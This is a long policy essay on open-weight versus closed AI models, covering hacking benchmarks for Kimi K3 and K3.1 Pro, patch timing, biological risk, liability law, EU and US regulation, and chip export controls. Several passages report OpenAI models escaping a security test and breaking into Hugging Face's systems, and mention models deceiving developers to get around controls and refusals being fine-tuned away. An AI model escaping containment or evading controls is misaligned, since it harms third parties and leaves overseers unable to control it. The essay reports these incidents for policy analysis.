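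Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than one might expect from its coding results. UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but far behind the best American models at 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

The testers also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The top American models did so for an average of 20 of the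 41 flaws.

The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer would have got less help from those models, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. These scores therefore overstate the difference in how much help an attacker could get from each.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone training a model on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. This explanation is a guess. If it is right, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking ability to open ones, though Moonshot's next model showed that any such delay was short.

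### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company said it had cut hacking data before publishing the weights. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, one of the two models that the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw in June.

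AISI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges with stronger security. The first, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and a ban on weaker login methods, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). The testers turned off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi as released.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range, Zero Energy. Kimi refused nothing, and each of its successful attacks cost about $42.

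Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But the result shows that an open model can now do roughly what a leading closed model could do in June. Moonshot published the weights about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, so AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed broadly the same. By then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed Zero Energy.

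It isn't clear why Moonshot's precaution made so little difference. The company may have removed too little data. Or a model that is very good at programming may become good at hacking even without that data, in which case a developer could hardly remove its hacking ability without making it worse at programming.

None of these networks had human defenders, and AISI cautions that success doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended network. On The Last Ones, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. Zero Energy was more realistic in one respect, because it had no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The July tests may also have understated what open models can do, since AISI made no special effort to maximize their performance, and a determined attacker would.

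The size of the lag is also uncertain. Barry's estimate of six to seven months is at the upper end of AISI's range. *How far behind are open models?* describes a bias that can make such estimates too high. The first model to pass a given score has usually had some luck, and testers tend to run more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to get the lucky early result.

The past lag between closed and open models also may not predict the future one. In July, AISI wouldn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, has since matched a slightly better successor to Mythos Preview. The NCSC now expects that in 2027 open-weight models will match the best closed models of December 2026.

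### Is the preparation time long enough?

Preparation time helps only if defenders use it to fix the flaws that closed models find. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw that no open model can find yet. Its developer tells the software's maker, who needs *W* days to confirm the flaw and write a fix. Half of the organisations using the software install the fix within *m* days, half of the rest do so in the next *m* days, and so on. If open models can find the same flaw *L* days after the closed model did, and *L* is longer than *W*, the share of organisations still vulnerable at that point is

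2^(−(*L* − *W*)/*m*)

For *m*, Aspen Digital gives a median of 43 days, up from 32, to fully fix a flaw on the US government's list of flaws that attackers already exploit. The table assumes it takes 90 days to confirm the flaw and write the fix.

| Lag of open models (*L*) | Median time to install (*m*) | Still vulnerable when open models catch up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months (120 days) | 43 days | 62% |
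| 5 months (150 days) | 43 days | 38% |
| 7 months (210 days) | 43 days | 14% |
| 4 months (120 days) | 10 days | 13% |

At the short end of AISI's range, most organisations would still be exposed. But installing fixes in ten days instead of 43 would help them about as much as three more months of lag. Defenders can speed up their own patching, whereas the lag depends mostly on developers in China.

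Writing the fixes may take much longer than 90 days. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, so they could secure important software. The project also scanned more than 1,000 open-source programs and confirmed 1,587 serious flaws. According to Aspen Digital, by May 22 Anthropic had reported about 530 of these to the volunteers and companies who maintain the programs, and they had fixed 75.

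That is 12 or 13 fixes a week over roughly six weeks. At the same pace, the other 455 would take about eight more months, longer than the preparation time. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. The pace has probably improved since then. Martin reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates. But fixing flaws is now slower than finding them, so giving more people a model that finds them would not by itself speed up the repairs.

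A published fix also reveals the flaw to attackers. On average, attackers start exploiting a flaw less than a day after its disclosure, according to figures cited by Aspen Digital. They need only a model that can turn a known flaw into an attack, not one that could have found it. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones therefore helps defenders deal with undiscovered flaws, but does little to protect an organisation that takes six weeks to install a fix.

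### Defenders who can't use closed models

A head start for closed models helps only the defenders who can use them. When the US government restricted Mythos 5 in June 2026, a group of security experts wrote that the controls took the best tools from the people who most needed them. They called this the unilateral disarmament of Western defenders, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. They also said many of them already used other models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, for security work every day.

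Hugging Face had a similar problem in July, after OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into its systems. They took thousands of actions over about two and a half days. The company's investigators asked leading closed models to help analyse the evidence, but the closed models' safeguards blocked the requests, presumably because records of an attack look much like an attack. The investigators ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead.

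This is the best evidence for the letter's argument, even though Hugging Face signed the letter and its business depends on open models. But GLM-5.2 was useful despite being at least four months behind the frontier. The investigators needed a good model that no one could block them from using, rather than one as strong as the attacker's. A closed developer could partly meet that need by approving security teams in advance, but approved users can lose access too, as they did in June.

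Most small organisations would gain little directly from either kind of model. A village clinic has nobody to check a list of suspected flaws, and Aspen Digital warns that handing out models without people who can judge the results "delivers noise without signal". The clinic depends on software makers and security companies to find and fix flaws. A closed developer could vet most of these companies and give them access first, because there are few enough of them. That weakens the case for immediately publishing a model with advanced hacking skills, though early access for selected companies requires trusting the developer to choose fairly.

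### Attacks in autumn 2026

For some time, evidence from real attacks did little to support the more alarming forecasts. According to Epoch AI, sceptics noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests and that GPT-5.5's release had caused no catastrophe. As late as September 22, Martin reported no large rise in attacks since the summer's warnings.

That changed in the autumn. On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software built for authorised security testing, which lets an AI agent search a target for weaknesses and exploit them. The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups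 were using it. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks the NCSC described caused downtime, and others gave attackers access to networks that they could use later.

The NCSC said these programs were cheap to use because attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised online access to models, including closed ones. This matches the NCSC's earlier forecast that most attacker groups would adapt commercial and open-source models rather than build their own.

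So open models contributed to the rise, but nobody has published how much. Attackers also misuse closed models directly. ISACA, an association for technology auditors and security staff, describes a Chinese-backed group that had Claude carry out 80% to 90% of the work in each of its operations. Mishcon de Reya warns that Anthropic's reports on such misuse probably understate what the most capable attackers do, because those attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

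Kimi K3.1 Pro can't have started the rise, because Moonshot published its weights two months after the rise began. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were already available when it began, but so were the attack programs and the resellers. To separate their effects, investigators would need to identify the model used in each attack, which is difficult when the model runs on the attacker's own machine.

The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it saw. The attacks were easy to detect because they were noisy, though future programs may be stealthier. These findings fit neither side's argument well. Keeping the strongest new model closed would not have stopped attackers who were using cheap models on old flaws. The victims also did not need a model as good as the attackers', because most could have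 protected themselves by installing existing patches and closing forgotten accounts.

If an attacker can run a stronger model like Kimi K3.1 Pro against a hardened network for $42 per success, companies that follow ordinary security advice may no longer be safe. But this prediction is based on simulated networks, and no public report yet shows an open-weight model breaking into a real, well-defended one.

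### Why biology may be different

Amodei's main example of an advantage for attackers comes from biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing a defence would take years. He considers Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, an example of how slow even the best case is.

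In the formula above, *W* would then be longer than *L*. If an open model gained this ability five months after a closed one, and a vaccine took two years, nobody would have the vaccine when the open model appeared. Software makers can copy a patch to a million computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured, and given to each person. A company can also restore its computers from a backup after an attack, whereas people infected with a virus can pass it on and may die.

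Giving defenders the same model would help less against biological attacks than against cyberattacks. It might help researchers design a vaccine sooner, but they would still have to wait for trials and manufacturing. Closed access would also be easier to arrange, because far fewer organisations develop vaccines than run computer networks. But some biological defences don't depend on knowing which virus is coming. Before any dangerous model exists, companies that sell DNA can check orders, and governments can stockpile masks and improve ventilation.

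Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that many virus researchers could already make a biological weapon, but almost none do, partly because their long training also teaches them professional ethics. An AI adviser could give someone the same ability without that training. The essay predicts that large AI companies' safeguards will fail in the long term, as smaller open models spread to people's own computers.

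There is much less evidence for these fears than for those about hacking. AISI can let a model attack a simulated network and count the steps it completes, but no one can safely run the equivalent test with a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus in their laboratory trial, which was inconclusive. Amodei's claim that biology favours attackers therefore remains a conjecture, though it is well established that vaccines are slow to produce.

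## Accountability for harm

Defenders won't stop every attack or accident, so it matters who has to answer for the harm. Both sides claim to offer more accountability. Supporters of open weights say that anyone can examine a published model, while outsiders have to trust a closed developer. Supporters of closed models say that a court or regulator at least knows whom to hold responsible. Both claims are largely true, because the two sides mean different things by accountability.

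| Sense of accountability | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Being open to inspection | Outsiders see the model's answers and whatever the developer publishes | Anyone can study and alter the model itself, though rarely its training data |
| Having a duty to explain and report | The developer has records of use, and a law can make it report them | The developer can describe the model at release but has no records from other people's copies |
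| Being liable for damage | One company usually trains the model, runs it and knows the account holder | Several people may share the blame, and some of them are anonymous |

*Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, argues that "open" and "closed" are too imprecise for this subject, because a developer can publish some components of an AI system and withhold others. These components include the weights, the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives the model before a user types anything) and the records of what the system did.

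Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug. A researcher with the weights can ask the model the same question a thousand times and measure how often it makes that mistake. To find out why this patient got this answer, she also needs the system prompt and the conversation log, which only the company running the chatbot has. Publishing weights therefore helps people find a model's faults but does little to explain a particular incident, and even less to trace someone who misused a private copy. The developer of a closed model usually has everything an investigator would need, but outsiders can't see it unless the developer agrees or a court orders disclosure.

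### From release to harm

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a capable model. A hobbyist fine-tunes a copy until it stops refusing requests, then uploads the result to a hosting site. A criminal downloads it, uses it to run phone scams, and defrauds a pensioner of $20,000.

The developer couldn't foresee this particular hobbyist or pensioner, but it could foresee that somebody would remove the refusals, since people had already done this to many other open models. It could have tested a version without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or kept the weights private. But it could hardly have removed the ability to run a scam, because a scam needs little more than fluent, persuasive conversation, which honest customers also want.

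The hobbyist knew that the new version would help anyone with almost anything, and could have kept it private or shared it only with researchers. The hosting site could see from the description that the model was promoted for its lack of refusals, and could have rejected the upload or removed it before the criminal found it. The criminal could have prevented all of the harm and is plainly the most to blame. He is also the hardest to find, because he ran the model on his own computer and no company has a log of what he did.

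American courts sometimes judge carelessness by a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person should take a precaution if

*B* < *PL*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *L* is the loss it would prevent, and *P* is the probability of that loss. Suppose the hosting site carries 10,000 models that their makers advertise as never refusing a request, and that reviewing each one costs $50, or $500,000 in all. If the reviews would prevent 100 scams of $20,000 each, they would save $2 million, and a careful host would do them. But if nine in ten of the scammers would get a similar model from another site, the reviews would save only $200,000, and the host could reasonably skip them. Each host then has an excuse as long as the others do nothing, which is an argument for one rule covering all large hosts.

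Hosts and downstream developers often have little information about a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, a document that describes the model, and about three-quarters of the 500 included specific safety information. Only 21% referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. The most popular models were no better documented than the rest. Cards also rarely listed the other models used in training, so a company building on a model often can't tell where the model's behaviour came from.

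A clear ban on fraud wouldn't have protected the pensioner anyway. Chae and colleagues explain that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website only links to, if users had no real notice of them. Most of the 500 models also carry a standard open-source licence, which lets people use the model for any purpose. For example, Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under such a licence, and their model cards don't mention the policy.

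### When nobody controls the copies

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes in dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* that in cases like this, each party should answer for what it controls. Developers should answer for their training and release decisions, and hosts for the checks they make on files and the information they show about a model's origin. Companies that build products should answer for what they allow a model to do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to drink-driving, where the driver is responsible, but in many American states a bar can also be liable for serving someone who was visibly drunk.

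The principle works well for businesses. If a company's AI agent deletes a customer's records, the company should bear responsibility because it chose to let the agent do so without a person's approval. Its responsibility should be the same whether the model was open or closed, because the choice was the same.

The principle works less well after a release, when nobody controls every copy. Taken literally, it would let a developer escape responsibility by giving up control, while a developer that kept its model closed would remain responsible for everything. Nobel and colleagues find that American law already tends in this direction. A developer that releases weights "as is" can argue that it could not have prevented what other people did with them, and open-source licences almost always disclaim liability. Negligence law also rarely compensates purely financial losses, so the pensioner might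 get nothing from the developer even if it had been careless. A developer may therefore face the least legal risk if it releases a dangerous model irreversibly.

The same article points out that openness about safety can increase a developer's legal risk, because internal tests and logs give an injured person's lawyers evidence that the developer knew about a problem. A developer concerned only with avoiding lawsuits would therefore publish its weights and hide its test results, which would be bad for everyone else.

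Buytaert accepts that release could be the last chance for anyone to meaningfully control a very dangerous model. The principle makes most sense if publishing is treated as an act of control, for which the developer answers afterwards. The developer would be responsible for what it knew or should have found out by the time of release, including how easily people could remove the safeguards, but not for every later crime. A developer that published a model knowing it could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would be at fault, even if it couldn't predict who the attacker would be. The developer in the scam example probably would not be at fault.

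Liability has another limit, for closed models as well as open ones, because a developer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected liability is at most $50 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it only one two-hundredth of the incentive it needs to prevent the damage. For very large harms, governments need rules that apply before release, because no court could collect enough money afterwards.

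Nobel and colleagues suggest weakening the legal defences of people who recklessly distribute dangerous components, while protecting developers who disclose information that helps others check a model. Businesses that use open models could also have a duty to read the model card and known warnings, and to make more thorough checks for riskier uses. Nobel and colleagues warn that broad liability could destroy small volunteer projects, which have no insurance or legal department, and leave the field to large companies.

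### Documentation duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act deals mainly with the duty to explain and report. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as amended in July 2026.

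Open-source developers don't have to supply either set of documentation if they publish the weights and describe the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that developers outside the EU don't need a European representative for such a model. Open-source developers still have to meet the copyright and training-data requirements. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that developers lose the exemption if they require payment for commercial use. Kimi K3 may therefore not qualify, because its licence requires large hosting companies to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

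The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Developers of these models, open or closed, have to test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules, although developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An open developer can meet the testing requirement as well as a closed one can, but it will hear about many incidents only if a victim or journalist reports them.

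Someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for documentation only if the modification is very large, and even then has to document only the changes. As a rough guide, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out how much computation the original took, the cutoff for models with systemic risk is a third of the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

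Some arithmetic shows how little this rule covers. Training takes about six operations for each token and each weight that the model uses to process it. Suppose a model uses 50 billion weights per token and its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

This is just above the threshold for systemic risk, and a third of it is 4 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens to remove its refusals would take the hobbyist 3 × 10^20 operations, about 1/13,000 of the amount needed to count. On chips that perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rent for $3 an hour, the fine-tuning would cost about $600, while a modification large enough to count would cost more than $8 million.

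The amount of computation a modification uses is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes the danger. However, the Commission's test is only indicative. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a modification has to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing the safeguards from a very capable model arguably does. A court could eventually decide that a modification using little computation makes someone responsible, but most people who fine-tune models can assume for now that the rule doesn't apply to them.

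### Compensation in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, even if they weren't careless, and it treats software as a product whether people download it or use it online. It covers products that reach the EU market after December 9, 2026, so it doesn't apply to Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out earlier. Each member state has to put the directive into national law, which the German parliament did in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

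The directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers develop and supply outside any commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research should qualify, but a company that gives away weights to sell more chips or hosting may not, because the directive also covers products that businesses supply free of charge. Heise's *Software providers beware* notes that lawyers still disagree about how far the exemption reaches.

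The directive would do little for the pensioner, since it doesn't cover purely financial losses. A hospital couldn't claim for an attack on its computers, because only individuals can claim, and not for property or data they use for work. A patient hurt by a chatbot's advice would have a better case than either, but it would be harder for a patient to claim if they were hurt because criminals had used a model to shut down the hospital, since the directive describes foreseeable use in terms of lawful behaviour.

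Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer, regardless of how much computation the modification took. Unless other safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product in a way its original maker's risk assessment hadn't foreseen. A company that sold a version of a model without its refusals could therefore be liable even if the changes cost only $600. The hobbyist, who gave the model away and wasn't running a business, would probably be exempt. Oddly, a developer that carefully documents how people could remove its safeguards makes it harder to pass responsibility to whoever removes them, because it has foreseen the change.

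Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably appeared after the product went on sale. This defence is weaker for a closed developer, because the directive treats a product as under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. An open developer can publish a corrected model but can't make anyone install it, and a manufacturer isn't responsible when the owner fails to install a safety update.

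The directive also makes it easier to sue a secretive company. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court must presume the product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. These rules are most useful against closed developers, who have the evidence, and don't help if someone ran a private copy and kept no records.

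If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against its importer or European representative. The AI Act's exemption for open-source developers may mean there is no representative to sue. A distributor can also become liable if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked. It is unclear whether this would apply to a site that hosts free downloads.

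### American state laws

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers responsible for modified versions of their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them. They would have remained responsible for a modified version unless someone else had spent at least $10 million fine-tuning it.

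Nobel and colleagues write that open-weight frontier models could not have met the bill's requirements for monitoring and control after release. This is somewhat too strong, because the final version's shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled. But the duty of care extended to other people's modified copies, so publishing a very capable model would have been a serious legal risk. The bill would have corrected the incentive to escape responsibility by giving up control, but a developer could have been sued over a stranger's $600 modification. Newsom himself objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

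The law that California adopted instead, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and concentrates on disclosure. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's law takes effect at the same time and adds the annual independent audit that OpenAI preferred to the Massachusetts evaluations.

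California and New York leave enforcement to the state, so neither law gives the victim of an accident a new right to compensation. California's law, SB 53, also does not cover most open models. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took over 10^26 operations to train, and Chae and colleagues found that only a few models, all closed, were known or expected to exceed that level. The developer of the model in the calculation above would have to report incidents under European law, but training that model took only about an eighth of the computation in California's threshold.

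### Closed developers in court

OpenAI is the best test of whether closed developers are accountable in practice. Florida sued it on June 1, 2026. Gold's *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it’s unsafe for children* reports that the state accuses the company of deceptive practices, negligence and breaking product liability law, and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings.

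Eight more states filed separate suits on October 14. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT too agreeable and human-like so that people would trust it and use it for longer. The states say ChatGPT has reinforced users' delusions, given dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. They want damages, penalties and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that they share human values. OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

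The suits show the main advantage of concentrating responsibility in one firm. OpenAI trained the model, designed the product, advertised it and kept the conversations, so it can't blame a stranger who modified the weights. It also has enough money to make suing it worthwhile. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety.

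The state lawsuits also show how slowly this kind of accountability works. The states are suing over harm that they say has already happened, and no court has yet ruled on their claims. Outsiders still don't know what OpenAI's staff knew about the risks. Miller (2026), in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*, reports that state attorneys general were demanding internal documents from the company in June. If Florida is right that OpenAI suppressed warnings, the company hid them until a government investigated with legal powers that parents and independent researchers don't have. The suits also cover only part of the country. Eight states joined the October action, compared with 42 attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

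Much of the states' case would also work against an open model that a company had turned into a product. A business that offered a companion chatbot based on Qwen would have designed it, advertised it and kept its logs too. But if a teenager downloaded a model and ran it at home, there would be no advertising to call deceptive and no record of the conversation outside the teenager's computer. The state would have to argue that publishing the weights was itself careless.

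A closed developer also has no control over people who aren't its customers. Writing for Mozilla, which signed the July letter, Krikorian (2026) argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a company can cut off an account, but the people who most worry Amodei were never customers. He is right that banning a scammer from ChatGPT does little if the scammer can download something nearly as good. But some attackers do use closed models, such as the Chinese-backed group that used Claude, and their accounts leave evidence.

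OpenAI's own agents raise a different problem because the company is both developer and user. When its models escaped from a security test in July and broke into Hugging Face, no outside modifier, host or customer was involved, so OpenAI was clearly responsible. OpenAI has since disclosed other cases of its agents misbehaving. These disclosures reveal more than anyone could learn about agents running on private copies of an open model, but outsiders can't check whether the list is complete.

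The law only partly fills that gap. SB 53 requires a developer that loses control of a model to report it as a critical incident if someone dies or is injured. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injured nobody might meet neither condition, so California could still depend on the developer to report it voluntarily.

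## Whether published weights can be regulated

Courts and regulators can act only against people they can find, and anyone might hold a copy of published weights. Some people conclude that open-weight models are beyond regulation:

1. Once a developer publishes weights, anyone can copy them, and no government can find every copy.
2. A rule that a government can't enforce against most copies achieves little.
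3. So regulating open-weight models is pointless.

The first premise is right. Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, so hundreds of copies could exist before an official finished drafting an order. But the conclusion leaves out the time before publication, when one company holds the weights and its government can tell it to wait.

The second premise is too strong. Most people who use a large model go through a host, a cloud company or an employer, and a law can apply to any of those. A rule can keep a model from spreading if it applies before publication, but after that it can only make the model harder or riskier to use, which would deter a bank much more than a criminal.

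### Where a law could act

| Who must obey | What the rule can stop | What it can't stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The release itself | Copies already made, or releases by developers in other countries |
| Hosting site | Easy public downloads | Downloads from foreign sites and transfers between users |
| Cloud provider | Renting the model, or the chips to run it, to customers it can identify | Use on people's own machines |
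| Chip supplier | Training and use on a very large scale | Use of chips it has already sold, and small models on ordinary computers |
| Business user | Use in workplaces and products that inspectors can check | Use by people with no business to lose |
| Government buyer | Use by public agencies and their suppliers | Use by anyone who doesn't sell to the government |

Under Buytaert's principle that responsibility follows control, rules would apply at several of these points, much as governments set safety standards for car makers and separately require drivers to pass a test. He adds on dri.es that officials should block publication only rarely.

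Cloud providers are useful to regulators because few people own the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for K3. Someone who wants to run it privately will probably have to rent them, and the provider can ask who the customer is. Regulators may lose this advantage if models come to need fewer chips. If the number needed for a given ability halved every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib estimate for training computation, a model as capable as K3 would need eight chips after two years and one after four.

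### Published technology in export law

American export law covers software and technical information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main rules, which do not cover unclassified software and technology that the owner has "published". Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing if the owner doesn't restrict redistribution. An American developer can therefore publish its weights worldwide without an export licence.

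In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the export of some model weights for the first time. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any used in later fine-tuning. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

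The rule did not cover published weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that whether an open model qualified for this exclusion would depend on its licence terms. A licence that forbade users to share copies would probably have disqualified a model. It is less clear whether Kimi K3's conditions on large commercial hosts would have done so.

This meant a developer would have needed permission to send a powerful closed model to one customer in India, but could have posted the same weights publicly without it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. That August, the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, signalled that he opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Commerce formally abolished the class for weights in November 2026.

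Another oddity arose in June 2026, when Anthropic's models were withdrawn and Commerce treated a foreigner's use of a closed model as an export. On that reading, one answer from Fable 5 to a user in Canada could require a licence, even though downloading every weight in an open model would not.

The Commerce Department could narrow the exemption for published material. It already keeps control of some encryption software, and of ready-to-print files for gun parts, even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for very dangerous weights would make American developers think hard before publishing. It would have no effect on copies already abroad and very little effect on developers in China.

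Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage where a few identifiable companies handle something everyone else needs. Publishing a model's weights ends their role as a chokepoint, but the chips used to train the next model remain one.

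The history of export controls supports this distinction. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) finds that controls on digital goods such as software and data have been far less successful than controls on physical ones. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* adds that controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would end open access. Hostile users could still steal the weights or get them through an intermediary.

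### The November rule on chips

Chinese companies already needed American permission to buy advanced AI chips, but they could rent the same chips in data centres in other countries. On November 19, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply these chips to any data centre in the world that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

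Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or risk losing access to American chips. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the seller reports the sale. The Commerce Department thinks chips are unusually likely to be diverted from those countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have ended up in China.

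According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip rates about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, enough to run roughly 12 copies of Kimi K3 at Moonshot's recommended minimum.

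Training a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the European threshold for systemic risk, would by contrast take 760 H100s about 15 months if each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A laboratory can't avoid the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several linked data centres, because the rule counts linked sites together.

The November rule could therefore delay the next Chinese open model, but it would have almost no effect on those already published. It would delay a closed Chinese model just as much. The rule's success depends on whether data-centre operators can find out who really owns their customers, and on how many chips Chinese laboratories can get at home.

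### One model and three governments

Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a model's weights and an American site hosts them. A German engineering company downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model and runs it on its own servers. Six months later, researchers discover that the model gives novices real help in making a nerve agent.

China had the best chance to prevent this, because it could have told the laboratory not to publish. Now it can order Chinese sites to remove the file, and it can stop the laboratory from publishing a successor.

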